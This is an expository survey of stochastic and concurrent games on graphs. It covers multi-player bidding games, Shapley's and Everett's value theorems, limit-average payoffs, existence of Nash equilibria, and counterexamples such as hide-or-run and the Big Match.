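### Bidding games with many players

Discrete-bidding games, where budgets and bids are whole numbers of coins, are a natural class of concurrent games that are determined. The winner of each auction shares the bid equally among the other players. Each vertex has one fixed order of the players for handing out leftover coins and another for breaking ties. Avni and Murra call such tie-breaking linear.

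For two players, researchers had usually looked for a threshold budget above which a player wins and below which the opponent does. Avni and Sadhukhan (2025), in *Mean-payoff and Energy Discrete-Bidding Games*, proved determinacy for two-player energy games, where one player tries to keep a running total of weights from falling below zero. With three players, a threshold for one player's budget is not enough to determine whether that player wins, because the split of coins between the other two also matters. In an example from Avni and Murra, player 1 has 3 coins and needs to win one of the first two auctions against players 2 and 3, who have 8 coins between them. Ties go to player 1. If the opponents hold 4 coins each, player 2 wins the first auction with a bid of 4, which leaves budgets of 5, 0 and 6, and player 3 wins the second. If one opponent holds all 8 coins, player 1 wins. For example,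 if that opponent wins the first auction with a bid of 4, player 1 enters the second with 5 coins against 4 and 2.

Avni and Murra nevertheless prove that the game is determined for every division of the players into two coalitions X and Y and for any Muller objective, where the set of vertices visited infinitely often decides who wins. For each position of the token and distribution of budgets, they draw up a table of the two coalitions' bids and mark each entry with the coalition that would win from there in the turn-based version where X reveals its actions first. The table must have a row containing only X's or a column containing only Y's. This requirement is weaker than the one Bordais and colleagues impose, because it has to hold for only one marking of the table.

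The proof relies on only the highest bid in a coalition mattering. Suppose a member of Y makes the top bid but does not get a full column of Y's. Then some member of X can match the bid and win the tie. If that player's row is not full either, some member of Y ranks higher still. A linear order has no cycles, so this process must stop, and it can stop only at a full row or column.

A game may not be determined if its tie-breaking rule contains a cycle. In Avni and Murra's counterexample, four players have one coin each. Players 1 and 2 want the token to go to t, players 3 and 4 want to prevent this, and the winner of the first auction decides whether it goes there. In ties between two opponents, 3 beats 1, 1 beats 4, 4 beats 2, and 2 beats 3. The rule also specifies a winner for every other tie. The table shows who moves the token.

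| Bids of players 1, 2 | 3 and 4 bid 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

No row contains only players 1 and 2, and no column contains only players 3 and 4, so neither coalition has a winning strategy. Under any linear rule, the player ranked first could bid the one coin and win.

Avni and Murra also show that multi-player bidding games with limit-average payoffs have a value in pure strategies. They first consider a finite version of the game, which stops as soon as a combination of position and budgets repeats. Its payoff is the average weight of the cycle just closed. By determinacy, for each possible payoff, either coalition X can force at least that much or the opposing coalition can hold X to less. The value is the highest payoff that X can force. To play the infinite game,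 a coalition deletes closed cycles from the history and continues as in the finite game. Every cycle then has an average at least as good for that coalition as the value, so the whole play does too.

### Shapley's argument for discounted payoffs

In the matching game, a player who picks 0 or 1 with equal probability wins with probability 1/2 whatever the opponent does. Both players can do this, so the value of the game is 1/2. A game has a value if the highest expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee, up to any small error, equals the lowest expected payoff to which player 2 can limit player 1.

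Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that every finite matrix game has a value in randomised strategies. Gimbert (2011) proves it geometrically in the lecture slides *Stochastic Games*. For any threshold, either player 2 has a mixture of columns that keeps the expected payoff of every row at or below the threshold, or a hyperplane separates the mixtures of columns from the payoff vectors that would meet this condition. In the second case, the hyperplane's coefficients give player 1 a mixture of rows whose expected payoff is above the threshold against every column.

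Shapley extended this to games that continue. Let f(w) be a guess at what the game is worth from vertex w. For each vertex v, form a matrix game in which actions a and b yield

r(v, a, b) + λ · Σ_w δ(v, a, b)(w) · f(w).

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the discounted expected value of continuing, calculated from the guess. Let Φ(f)(v) be the value of this matrix game. Shapley's operator Φ turns one set of guesses into another.

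If two guesses differ by at most d at every vertex, the matrix entries differ by at most λd. Changing each entry of a matrix by at most λd changes the matrix's value by at most λd. So each application of Φ shrinks the largest difference between two guesses to at most λ times its previous size. Such an operator, called a contraction, has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly to any starting guess gives a sequence that converges to that point.

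This fixed point is the value of the game. At each vertex, player 1 plays an optimal strategy of the matrix game built from the fixed point. The expected discounted reward over n rounds, plus λⁿ times the expected fixed-point value at the vertex then reached, is at least the fixed-point value at the start. The λⁿ term vanishes as n grows, so player 1 guarantees at least the fixed-point value. The same argument for player 2 gives the matching upper bound, so both players have optimal stationary strategies.

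The matching game becomes an infinite game if a mismatch leads to another round. Let a match pay player 1 a reward of 1 and stop the game, and let a mismatch pay nothing and return to the same vertex, with discount factor λ. If x is the value, the matrix is:

| | Player 2 picks 0 | Player 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks 0 | 1 | λx |
| Player 1 picks 1 | λx | 1 |

Both players do best by choosing 0 and 1 with equal probability, so the value x satisfies x = (1 + λx)/2, which gives x = 1/(2 − λ). At λ = 1/2 the value is 2/3. Starting from a guess of 0, the operator produces 1/2, 5/8, 21/32 and so on, and the distance to 2/3 falls by a factor of four each time. As λ tends to 1, the value tends to 1, because a match is certain to occur eventually and discounting reduces the payoff from a later match by less and less.

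In Shapley's own games, stopping plays the role of discounting, and the proof uses the largest probability of continuing in place of λ. According to *Discounted Stochastic Games*, a stationary strategy that falls short by at most ε in each matrix game can fall short by ε/(1 − λ) in the whole game. This possible loss grows as λ approaches 1, reaching 100ε at λ = 0.99.

### Terminal rewards

Without discounting, Φ is no longer a contraction and may have many fixed points. Suppose player 2 alone decides at a vertex whether to stay or end the game and give player 1 a reward of 1. The equation is then x = min(x, 1), and every x up to 1 solves it. The value is 0, because player 2 can stay forever.

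Everett's *Recursive Games* (1955) dealt with this problem for terminal rewards, showing that these games have a value and that, for every ε > 0, each player has a stationary strategy that comes within ε of it. One can find payoffs that player 1 can guarantee by checking a single round, without looking for a fixed point. Let w assign a number w(v) to each vertex v, and consider the matrix game at v with w as the continuation value. If the value of this matrix game is greater than w(v) wherever w(v) is positive, and at least w(v) elsewhere, then player 1 can guarantee w(v) by playing optimally in these matrix games.

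Under this strategy the expected promise never falls, and it rises by at least some fixed amount at every visit to a vertex with a positive promise. Since the promises are bounded, such visits stop with probability 1. The play then either ends, and player 1 receives the terminal reward, or stays forever among vertices whose promises are at most 0. An endless play has payoff 0, so player 1 gets at least what was promised in that case too. The same argument with the inequalities reversed gives upper bounds that player 2 can enforce. It remains to show that the lower and upper bounds can be made arbitrarily close. *Recursive matrix games* (1972) later gave another proof, by induction.

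This method resolves the stalemate at (1, 1) in the battery game. Let device 1 receive 1 if its message gets through and 0 otherwise. If w is the promise at (1, 1), the matrix game is:

| | Device 2 jams | Device 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Device 1 sends | 0 | 1 |
| Device 1 waits | 1 | w |

For w below 1, its value is 1/(2 − w), which is greater than w because (1 − w)² is positive. Device 1 can therefore guarantee every w below 1, and the value is 1. For w = 0.9, device 1 sends with probability 1/11 in each slot. If device 2 jams, the message is lost only if device 1 sends in the same slot, so the message gets through with probability at least 10/11. If device 2 never jams, the message gets through with probability 1.

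### Limit averages

For limit averages, the natural candidate for the value is the limit of the discounted values as λ tends to 1. Bewley and Kohlberg showed in 1976 that this limit exists. Polynomial equations and inequalities can define the discounted value, so for λ close to 1 it has an expansion in possibly fractional powers of 1 − λ. As Gimbert explains, negative powers cannot occur because the normalised values are bounded, so the limit is the constant term.

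Fractional powers occur even in the battery game. With discounting, and a reward of 1 when the message gets through, the value at (1, 1) is

x = (1 + λ − √((1 − λ)(1 + 3λ))) / (2λ).

Near λ = 1 this is about 1 − √(1 − λ), so it approaches its limit much more slowly than the value of the repeated matching game does.

| λ | Repeated matching game | Battery game at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.382 |
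| 0.9 | 0.909 | 0.718 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.904 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.990 |

The existence of the limit does not show that a player can guarantee it as a long-run average. A stationary strategy that is optimal for one fixed λ may do badly over an infinite play, because a patient opponent can exploit its fixed probabilities. Mertens and Neyman (1982) solved this problem in *Stochastic games have a value* by letting player 1 adjust λ during play.

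Mertens and Neyman's strategy for player 1 divides the play into blocks and follows an optimal λ-discounted strategy within each block. A running score compares the rewards received so far with those expected from the values of the visited vertices. When the score is high, player 1 moves λ closer to 1 for the next block, giving more weight to the future, and when it drops, player 1 lowers λ. The score never falls below a fixed floor. They prove that under this strategy the expected value of the current vertex hardly declines and the score is rarely at its floor, which together keep the average reward within ε of the limit value.

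For each ε, the theorem also gives a single strategy that is good both in infinite plays and in every finite game of more than N rounds, where N does not depend on the opponent's strategy. Mertens and Neyman credit Monash with an independent but weaker result, in which N may depend on the opponent's strategy.

Proofs in this area have not always been reliable, even for turn-based games. Mertens and Neyman credit Gillette, and Liggett and Lippman, with showing that these games have a limit-average value. Gimbert reports that Gillette's proof relied on a false theorem, that the 1969 correction by Liggett and Lippman contained another error, and that Bewley and Kohlberg gave a valid proof in 1978.

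### Borel payoffs

Blackwell studied infinite games with simultaneous moves and arbitrary payoffs over plays. Vervoort (1996), in *Blackwell Games*, notes that Blackwell proved the existence of a value only for objectives that are open sets or countable intersections of open sets. These include reachability and Büchi objectives but not all parity objectives. In 1998, Martin proved that a value exists for every bounded Borel payoff function when both players have finitely many actions at each step.

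Martin's proof reduces the game to a turn-based one. Suppose the payoff lies between 0 and 1, and player 1 claims she can guarantee v. In each round, player 1 announces a number for every pair of actions, as a promise of what the game will be worth after that pair. The matrix game with these numbers must have a value of at least the current promise. Player 2 then picks a pair whose number is positive, and that number becomes the new promise. Player 1 wins if the payoff of the resulting play is at least the upper limit of the promises. This game is turn-based and its objective is Borel, so one of the players has a winning strategy by Martin's earlier theorem.

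If player 1 has a winning strategy, it provides a matrix after every history of the original game, and player 1 plays each matrix optimally. The expected promise never falls, so the expected payoff is at least v. If player 2 has a winning strategy instead, each pair of actions has a smallest promise at which this strategy would pick it. The matrix of these smallest promises has a value of at most v. If its value were higher, player 1 could announce slightly smaller numbers without breaking the rules, and player 2's strategy would have no pair to pick. By playing these matrices optimally, player 2 can hold the expected payoff to v plus an arbitrarily small error.

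The restriction to finitely many actions is necessary. If both players name a natural number and the larger one wins, each player can beat any given randomised strategy of the other with probability close to 1 by naming a large enough number, so neither can guarantee any fixed positive probability of winning.

These theorems treat a side of several players as a single player who draws a joint action, so its members may need to coordinate their random choices. Suppose two teammates and an opponent each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if the teammates agree with each other and differ from the opponent. With a shared coin, the team can play 0, 0 or 1, 1 with equal probability and win half the time. If the teammates draw independently, they can guarantee only a 1/4 chance of winning. The opponent still cannot hold them below 1/2, because either 0, 0 or 1, 1 wins at least half the time against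 any strategy the opponent fixes. The game therefore has no value when the teammates draw independently.

### Attaining and computing the value

A game can have a value that no strategy attains. In the battery game, device 1 can get arbitrarily close to 1 at (1, 1), but no strategy guarantees 1. How much memory a near-optimal strategy needs depends on the payoff. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the memory requirements for the first three rows below.

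| Payoff | Who always has an optimal strategy | What is enough to come within ε of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | both sides | a stationary strategy |
| Reachability | the side that avoids the target | a stationary strategy |
| Limit average | neither side | a strategy that may need infinite memory |
| Any bounded Borel payoff | neither side | a strategy that may depend on the whole history |

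The proofs also differ in how much they help to find the value. Shapley's operator gives increasingly accurate approximations, with a known bound on the error. Attia and Oliu-Barton give a formula for the limit-average value in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2019), almost four decades after Mertens and Neyman proved that this value exists. An exact value can be irrational even when every reward and the discount factor are rational, as in the battery game, whose value at (1, 1) is (3 − √5)/2 when λ = 1/2. Martin's theorem covers payoff functions that no algorithm can evaluate, so it cannot provide a general method for computing values.

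## Existence theorems for players with separate payoffs

For two opposed sides, the value is the payoff that each can expect from good play. Players with separate payoffs can gain or lose together, so the payoff a player can guarantee no longer determines the payoff that player gets. In the channel game with limit averages, a device cannot guarantee itself more than 0, because a rival can jam every slot, but if the three devices take turns, each gets 1/3.

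Existence theorems for such games therefore concern stable combinations of strategies. Let uᵢ(σ) be player i's expected payoff when the players use the strategies σ = (σ₁, …, σₖ). Then σ is an ε-equilibrium if no player i can get an expected payoff above uᵢ(σ) + ε by changing only their own strategy. A Nash equilibrium is the case ε = 0. Bruyère compares it to a contract that nobody wants to break as long as the others keep it (*Synthesis of Equilibria in Infinite-Duration Games on Graphs*).

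With two opposed players, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of optimal strategies, and its payoff is always the value of the game. The battery game has no Nash equilibrium at (1, 1) because device 1 has no optimal strategy there, but any two strategies that come within ε/2 of the value form an ε-equilibrium. With separate payoffs, different equilibria of the same game can have very different payoffs, so proving that an equilibrium exists does not guarantee any player a high payoff. For instance, endless collisions on the channel are an equilibrium in which every device gets 0.

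### Finite trees and discounted payoffs

Nash's theorem states that every one-round game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium in randomised strategies. Ummels and Wojtczak note that this extends to games on finite trees. One can work backwards from the last decisions to the root, finding an equilibrium of the one-round game at each vertex and replacing the vertex with that equilibrium's payoffs.

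Although an infinite play has no last decision, Fink and Takahashi independently proved in 1964 that games with discounted payoffs have a Nash equilibrium for any number of players. According to *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (2025), an equilibrium in stationary strategies exists for every discount factor.

When players have separate payoffs, a fixed-point theorem replaces Shapley's contraction argument. That argument relies on a matrix game having only one value, but a one-round game with separate payoffs can have several equilibria with different payoffs. If the other players use stationary strategies, player i faces a one-player problem and has a stationary best reply. Player i's stationary best replies form a convex set, and discounted payoffs vary continuously with the strategies, so Kakutani's theorem yields a combination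 of stationary strategies in which each is a best reply to the others.

Limit averages and terminal rewards lack this continuity. Suppose device 2 always waits at (1, 1) in the battery game. Device 1 then gets its message through with certainty if it sends with any fixed positive probability, however small, but never if that probability is 0.

### Agreements backed by threats

The rotation on the channel shows how players can stabilise an agreement. In the strategies given earlier, only device 1 sends at "collision". With limit averages, device 1 can exploit this by also sending at s1, where it is device 2's turn. The token then alternates between "collision" and s1, and device 1 earns 1/2 instead of 1/3. To prevent this, all devices can send at "collision", so that a device that disturbs the rotation causes endless collisions and earns 0.

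In many existence proofs, the players follow an agreed play, and if one of them deviates, the others switch to strategies that hold down that player's payoff. Thuijsman and Raghavan used such threats to prove that every turn-based limit-average game has a Nash equilibrium in pure finite-memory strategies.

For deterministic games, the proof starts with k two-player games, each between one player and a coalition of the others. Both sides of each game have positional optimal strategies. At first, every player i uses the optimal strategy from the game of i against the rest, so i's payoff is at least the value of that game at every vertex the play visits. If i leaves the play at a vertex v, the others switch to their optimal strategy against i. Player i controls v, so no move from v leads to a vertex with a higher value for i, and i cannot gain by deviating. The players only need to remember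 whether someone has deviated and who it was, which takes k + 1 memory states.

Carrying out a threat can hurt the players who make it. In a small game adapted from Bruyère, player 1 chooses at vertex a and player 2 at vertex b. Player 1 can end the game with a payoff of 1 for both players or move the token to b. Player 2 can end it with a payoff of 2 for both or move the token back to a. If the token moves between a and b forever, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 3.

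The players can agree that player 1 moves to b and player 2 ends the game there, with player 1 threatening to end it at a if player 2 sends the token back. This is a Nash equilibrium, but the threat isn't credible. If player 1 would end the game at the next visit to a, player 2 does better to end it at b first, so player 1 should move to b once more. If player 1 never ends the game, player 2 never will either.

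A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every history, even one that should never occur. This game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies. In *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, Brice (2025) treats limit-average games as a case where subgame-perfect equilibria may not exist. Bruyère reports that turn-based games with parity objectives always have one.

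### Two players who move simultaneously

In 2000, Vieille proved that every two-player limit-average game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, even with simultaneous moves and random transitions. Vrieze and Thuijsman had shown this in 1989 for absorbing games, in which the token can leave only one vertex.

Solan's *Uniform Equilibrium* explains the approach behind several of these proofs. The proofs start from stationary equilibria of discounted or otherwise simplified games and follow them to a limit. The limit strategies may be useless on their own. In the battery game, for example, device 1's optimal probability of sending at (1, 1) is about √(1 − λ) when λ is close to 1, so in the limit device 1 waits forever. The players therefore mostly follow the limit strategies but take certain other actions with small probabilities, and they punish anyone who deviates from this plan.

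When the plan is random, a single action may not reveal a deviation, so the other players compare the frequencies of a player's actions with the agreed probabilities and start punishing when the difference becomes too large. With a suitable margin, they are unlikely to punish a player who follows the plan.

Rare actions are harder to monitor. Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, distinguish rare actions that are repeated often enough to test statistically from those that end the game the first time they are played. Suppose a game ends only if two players press their buttons in the same round, and each should press with probability 1/100. The game then lasts 10,000 rounds on average, and each player presses about 100 times, which is often enough for a statistical test. If instead a single press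 ends the game, the others see at most one press and cannot tell whether its timing followed the plan. The agreement must then ensure that a player cannot gain by pressing earlier or later than planned.

### Punishing without a shared coin

A threat can hold a player only to their minmax value, which is the lowest payoff that the others can enforce, up to any small error, when the player replies optimally to their strategies. With one opponent, this is the value of a two-player zero-sum game, but with several it depends on whether they can coordinate their random choices.

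Consider a one-round game in which player 1 picks T or B, and players 2 and 3 each pick 0 or 1. The table shows player 1's payoff.

| | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This is the earlier game between two teammates and an opponent, with player 1 as the opponent. If players 2 and 3 share a coin that player 1 cannot see, they can hold player 1 to 1/2. They cannot do better, because player 1 can guarantee at least 1/2 by choosing T and B with equal probability.

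Without the coin, players 2 and 3 pick 1 with independent probabilities q and r. T fails with probability (1 − q)(1 − r) and B fails with probability qr. Their product is q(1 − q) · r(1 − r), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller probability is at most 1/4. Player 1 can therefore get at least 3/4 by choosing the action less likely to fail. With q = r = 1/2, the opponents hold player 1 to exactly 3/4.

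Suppose the players repeat this game forever, with limit-average payoffs, and agree on a play that gives player 1 an average of 0.6. If the others share a coin hidden from player 1, they can deter player 1 from deviating by threatening to lower this average to 1/2. Without such a coin they must randomise independently and can only hold player 1 down to 3/4, so every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives player 1 at least 3/4. The others cannot use a public coin instead, or their own past actions if player 1 observes them, because player 1 would see the outcome too.

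### Three or more players

It is still not known whether ε-equilibria always exist in limit-average games with more than two players, which Ummels and Wojtczak called an important open question in 2011. A closely related version asks for strategies that work in all sufficiently long finite games. Neyman (2026) calls this version a foundational open problem in game theory in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*.

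For some payoffs, equilibria exist with any number of players. Secchi and Sudderth proved in 2001 that a Nash equilibrium exists if every player has a safety objective. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński proved in 2004 that stationary ε-equilibria exist for reachability objectives. Other theorems restrict how the token moves. Limit-average games have stationary equilibria if they are irreducible, which roughly means that the token keeps returning to the same set of vertices whatever the players do. Flesch, Schoenmakers and Vrieze proved that ε-equilibria exist in games where each player alone controls one component of the vertex, as if each moved a token on a separate board.

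Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze give a three-player absorbing game that shows how adding a third player changes things. In each round, every player either continues or quits. The game ends as soon as someone quits, and if nobody ever does, all players get 0.

| Who quits first | Payoffs of players 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| only 1 | 1, 3, 0 |
| only 2 | 0, 1, 3 |
| only 3 | 3, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
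| 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 1, 1 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 |

This game has no stationary ε-equilibrium when ε is small, but it has a cyclic Nash equilibrium. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 in the first round, player 2 in the second and player 3 in the third, and then the cycle repeats. The expected payoffs g satisfy

g = ½(1, 3, 0) + ¼(0, 1, 3) + ⅛(3, 0, 1) + ⅛g,

so g = (1, 2, 1). If player 1 continues in the first round, the expected payoffs become (1, 1, 2), the same numbers shifted by one player. Player 1 gets 1 either way. Player 2 would get 1/2 on average by quitting too, against 2 by waiting, and player 3 would get 1 in both cases. The later rounds work the same way with the roles shifted.

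Solan proved in 1999 that every three-player absorbing game has an ε-equilibrium. His proof caps each player's reward for staying in the game at that player's minmax value and follows the discounted equilibria of this modified game as λ tends to 1. If the limit strategies end the game, they form an ε-equilibrium when backed by threats. Otherwise, either the players can stay forever under threats, or leaving the vertex gives every player at least the limit payoff. In the second case, they leave through actions played with small probability, or take turns as in the example. Solan also proved that ε-equilibria exist in absorbing games between two teams of any size, where members of the same team have identical payoffs.

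This approach fails with four players. In the three-player example, the players could stay close to "always continue" by spreading each probability of 1/2 over many rounds. Solan and Vieille constructed a four-player game in which, for small enough ε, no ε-equilibrium stays close to a single stationary combination in this way.

For such games they worked with a sequence of payoff vectors. Each vector is an approximate equilibrium payoff of a one-round game in which the players receive the next vector if play continues. In the three-player example the sequence is (1, 2, 1), (1, 1, 2), (2, 1, 1), repeated forever. A player might gain a little in every round, so the proof must also ensure that these gains don't add up to a large one.

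In 2025, Solan and Vieille extended this method to absorbing games with any number of players, provided that players receive nothing while the game continues, all terminal payoffs are positive, and the action tuples that keep the game going satisfy a further condition. Two such tuples are linked if they differ in one player's action, and every connected group of tuples must leave out some combination of the actions that appear in it. In a game where three players each have a button and play ends when at least two press at once, the tuples with at most one press form a single group. Players 1 and 2 each press in some tuple of the group, but the tuple in which both press ends the game, so the theorem applies. It does not apply if a single press ends the game, because then only the tuple with no press keeps the game going, and it forms a group with no missing combination.

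Players can jointly produce a public coin flip if at least two of them each have two actions that don't end the game. Each of the two picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the result depends on whether their picks match, so neither can bias it alone. Solan, Solan and Solan used lotteries of this kind in 2020 to settle the existence question for another class of absorbing games. The method doesn't work in a quitting game such as the three-player example, because any action other than "continue" ends the game.

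Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026), in *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, study stopping games, which are quitting games whose payoffs can change over time and depend on random outside events that all players observe. An ε-equilibrium exists for any number of players if future observations always contain enough fresh randomness, as an endless series of fair coin tosses does. Without this condition, an ε-equilibrium still exists for three players, but the question is open for more than three. The three-player result depends on dividing time into rounds, because three-player games in continuous time can lack ε-equilibria.

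### Signals from outside

A stronger existence theorem holds if the players can receive signals from a device. In a correlated ε-equilibrium, the device recommends actions, and nobody gains more than ε by ignoring the recommendations. Solan and Vieille proved in *Correlated Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that such an equilibrium exists in every finite limit-average game, for any number of players. The device sends private signals throughout the play, and these depend only on its earlier signals, not on the vertices or actions.

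Private signals can provide the hidden coin that players 2 and 3 lacked in the T or B game. The device can also reveal its recommendations after each round, so players see any disobedience immediately and don't need statistical tests to detect it.

Weaker devices are enough for some classes of games. Solan and Vohra (1999), in *Correlated Equilibrium, Public Signalling and Absorbing Games*, showed that absorbing games need only one private signal per player, sent before play begins. Simon and colleagues report from earlier work that a public signal in every round is enough for quitting games. All players learn from this signal whose turn it is to quit and with what probability, but it cannot strengthen a punishment, because the player to be punished sees it too.

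## Counterexamples: missing optimal strategies and missing equilibria

With discounted payoffs, two opposed players have optimal strategies, and any number of players with separate payoffs have a Nash equilibrium. With terminal rewards or limit averages, the existence theorems guarantee only strategies within ε > 0 of optimality or equilibrium. A few small games show that the ε cannot be removed from these theorems, and that getting this close may require unlimited memory or extremely small probabilities.

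### Hide-or-run

In *Concurrent Reachability Games*, de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman describe a snowball fight. One player, the runner, hides behind a small hill and wants to get home dry. The other, the thrower, has a single snowball. In each round the runner hides or runs, and the thrower throws or waits.

| | Thrower throws | Thrower waits |
|---|---|---|
| Runner runs | wet | home |
| Runner hides | safe, then home | another round |

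Once the thrower has missed, the runner can walk home safely. The runner loses by getting wet or by staying behind the hill forever. The battery game at (1, 1) is the same game, with sending in place of running and jamming in place of throwing.

As in that game, the runner succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε by running with probability ε in every round, because the single throw hits with probability at most ε, and without a throw the runner eventually gets home.

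No strategy for the runner succeeds with probability 1. If the runner never runs while the thrower still has the snowball, the thrower can wait forever, and the runner never gets home. Otherwise, there is a first round in which the runner runs with some positive probability p. If the thrower waits until that round to throw, the runner gets wet with probability p.

If the thrower never throws, the expected time to run also grows without bound as the guarantee approaches certainty. A runner who then runs with probability 1/100 in each round takes 100 rounds on average. A runner with memory can reduce the average to 50.5 rounds by secretly picking one of the first 100 rounds at random and running in that round. A throw still hits with probability at most 1/100. No strategy with a 99 per cent guarantee is faster, because it cannot run in any particular round with probability above 1/100.

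Hide-or-run is a counterexample to the claim that a player who can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 can also win with probability 1. De Alfaro and colleagues note that the claim is true for turn-based games, even with random transitions. It also holds in some games with simultaneous moves. In another of their games, a player with unlimited snowballs aims at one of two windows while the opponent stands behind one of them. A player who picks the window by coin toss before each throw scores a hit with probability 1, because a miss can be followed by another throw, whereas a badly timed run in hide-or-run cannot be retried.

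The thrower in hide-or-run does have an optimal strategy, since every strategy is optimal. The runner can push the thrower's chance of winning as close to 0 as desired, so no strategy guarantees the thrower a positive probability of winning. In *Concurrent two-player antagonistic games on graphs*, Bordais (2023) points out that in some very simple parity games neither player has an optimal strategy.

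Two copies of hide-or-run are enough to build such a game. Both players first pick 0 or 1. They then play hide-or-run, with player 1 as the runner if the numbers match and player 2 as the runner if they differ. In both copies the runner loses an endless play, which a parity objective can express by giving the two starting positions different priorities. The value is 1/2. To guarantee exactly 1/2, player 1 would have to choose 0 and 1 with equal probability and then get home with certainty as the runner, since player 2 can make player 1's chance of winning the other copy arbitrarily small. Player 2 faces the same problem.

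### A game without a Nash equilibrium

Ummels and Wojtczak use a terminal-reward game with the same structure. Player 1 is the runner and player 2 is the thrower. The table lists player 1's payoff first, and both players get 0 if the play never ends.

| | Player 2 throws | Player 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 runs | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Player 1 hides | 1, −1 | another round |

If player 1 runs with probability ε in every round, player 1 gets at least (1 − ε) · 1 + ε · (−1) = 1 − 2ε. Player 1's payoff in a Nash equilibrium must therefore be at least 1 − 2ε for every ε > 0, so it is exactly 1. Then, with probability 1, the play ends in an outcome that pays (1, −1), and player 2 gets −1.

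Player 2 can always improve on this. If player 1 never runs as long as player 2 waits, player 2 can wait forever and get 0. Otherwise, there is a first round in which player 1 runs with some probability p > 0. If player 2 waits until that round and then throws, player 2 gets p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1, which is more than −1. Hence the game has no Nash equilibrium.

Although the payoffs here add up to zero, the argument works whenever player 1 likes getting home best and player 2 likes it least. For example, if a hit gave player 1 a reward of 1/2 instead of −1, both players would prefer a hit to an endless play, and there would still be no equilibrium. Negative rewards are not essential either, since Ummels and Wojtczak give a limit-average variant in which all rewards are 0 or 1.

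This shows that Vieille's theorem does not extend to ε = 0, even for two players and deterministic transitions. The theorem itself is easy to confirm in this case. If player 1 runs with probability ε/2 in every round and player 2 throws at once, then player 2 has no better reply and player 1 would gain only ε by hiding for certain, so the strategies form an ε-equilibrium.

### The Big Match

In hide-or-run, the runner has a simple near-optimal strategy, which is to run with the same small probability in each round. Everett's theorem guarantees stationary near-optimal strategies for all terminal-reward games. The Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957, shows that limit-average games can lack such strategies.

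In each round, player 2 picks 0 or 1 and player 1 guesses the number. A correct guess earns player 1 a reward of 1, and a wrong guess earns nothing. Once player 1 guesses 1, play stops and the reward from that round repeats forever.

| | Player 2 picks 1 | Player 2 picks 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 guesses 1 | 1 forever | 0 forever |
| Player 1 guesses 0 | 0, another round | 1, another round |

Player 2 can keep player 1's expected payoff to at most 1/2 by tossing a fair coin in every round. According to *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019), the value is 1/2 for every fixed number of rounds and every discount factor. With discount factor λ, player 1's optimal stationary strategy guesses 1 with probability (1 − λ)/(2 − λ), which is 1/101 at λ = 0.99. This probability tends to 0 as λ tends to 1, so the limit strategy always guesses 0, and its payoff is 0 if player 2 always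 picks 1.

With limit averages, no stationary strategy guarantees player 1 more than 0. If player 1 guesses 1 with a fixed positive probability, player 2 can always pick 0, and the game eventually freezes at 0. Letting the probabilities depend on the round number, but not on player 2's past picks, doesn't help. For every ε > 0 there is a round N such that player 1 makes the first guess of 1 after round N with probability less than ε. Player 2 picks 0 up to round N and 1 from then on. If player 1 guesses 1 by round N, the game freezes at 0. If player 1 never guesses 1, every reward after round N is 0. The limit average can be positive only if the first guess of 1 comes after round N, so its expected value is below ε.

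A finite memory of player 2's past choices does not help player 1 either. Player 2 observes all actions, so if player 1's memory follows a fixed update function, player 2 can work out its current state. Suppose player 2 picks 0 whenever player 1 might guess 1, and picks 1 whenever player 1 is certain to guess 0. Because there are finitely many memory states, the positive probabilities of guessing 1 have a lower bound above 0. If rounds in which player 1 might guess 1 keep recurring, then with probability 1 player 1 eventually guesses 1 and the game freezes at 0. If those rounds stop, player 1 earns 0 in every later round.

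Blackwell and Ferguson showed in 1968 that player 1 can still come arbitrarily close to 1/2. In Renault's version of the strategy, M is a fixed positive whole number, and m is the number of 0s that player 2 has picked so far minus the number of 1s. Player 1 guesses 1 with probability

1/(m + M + 1)².

If player 2 has mostly picked 0, player 1 has earned well and rarely risks guessing 1. If player 2 has mostly picked 1, player 1 has earned little, but player 2 has risked a correct guess of 1. Player 1 then guesses 1 more often, and does so with certainty when m reaches −M.

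To see what this guarantees, let x = m + M and f(x) = x/(2(x + 1)). Score the game as 1 if it has frozen at 1, as 0 if it has frozen at 0, and as f(x) while it continues. For x ≥ 1, the expected score after the next round is the same as the current score, whichever number player 2 picks:

| Player 2's choice | Expected score after the round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/(x + 1)² + (1 − 1/(x + 1)²) · f(x − 1) = f(x) |
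| 0 | (1 − 1/(x + 1)²) · f(x + 1) = f(x) |

At x = 0 the score is 0 and cannot fall, so the expected score never drops below its starting value f(M). Since f(x) is always less than 1/2, the probability of freezing at 1 plus half the probability of never freezing is at least f(M).

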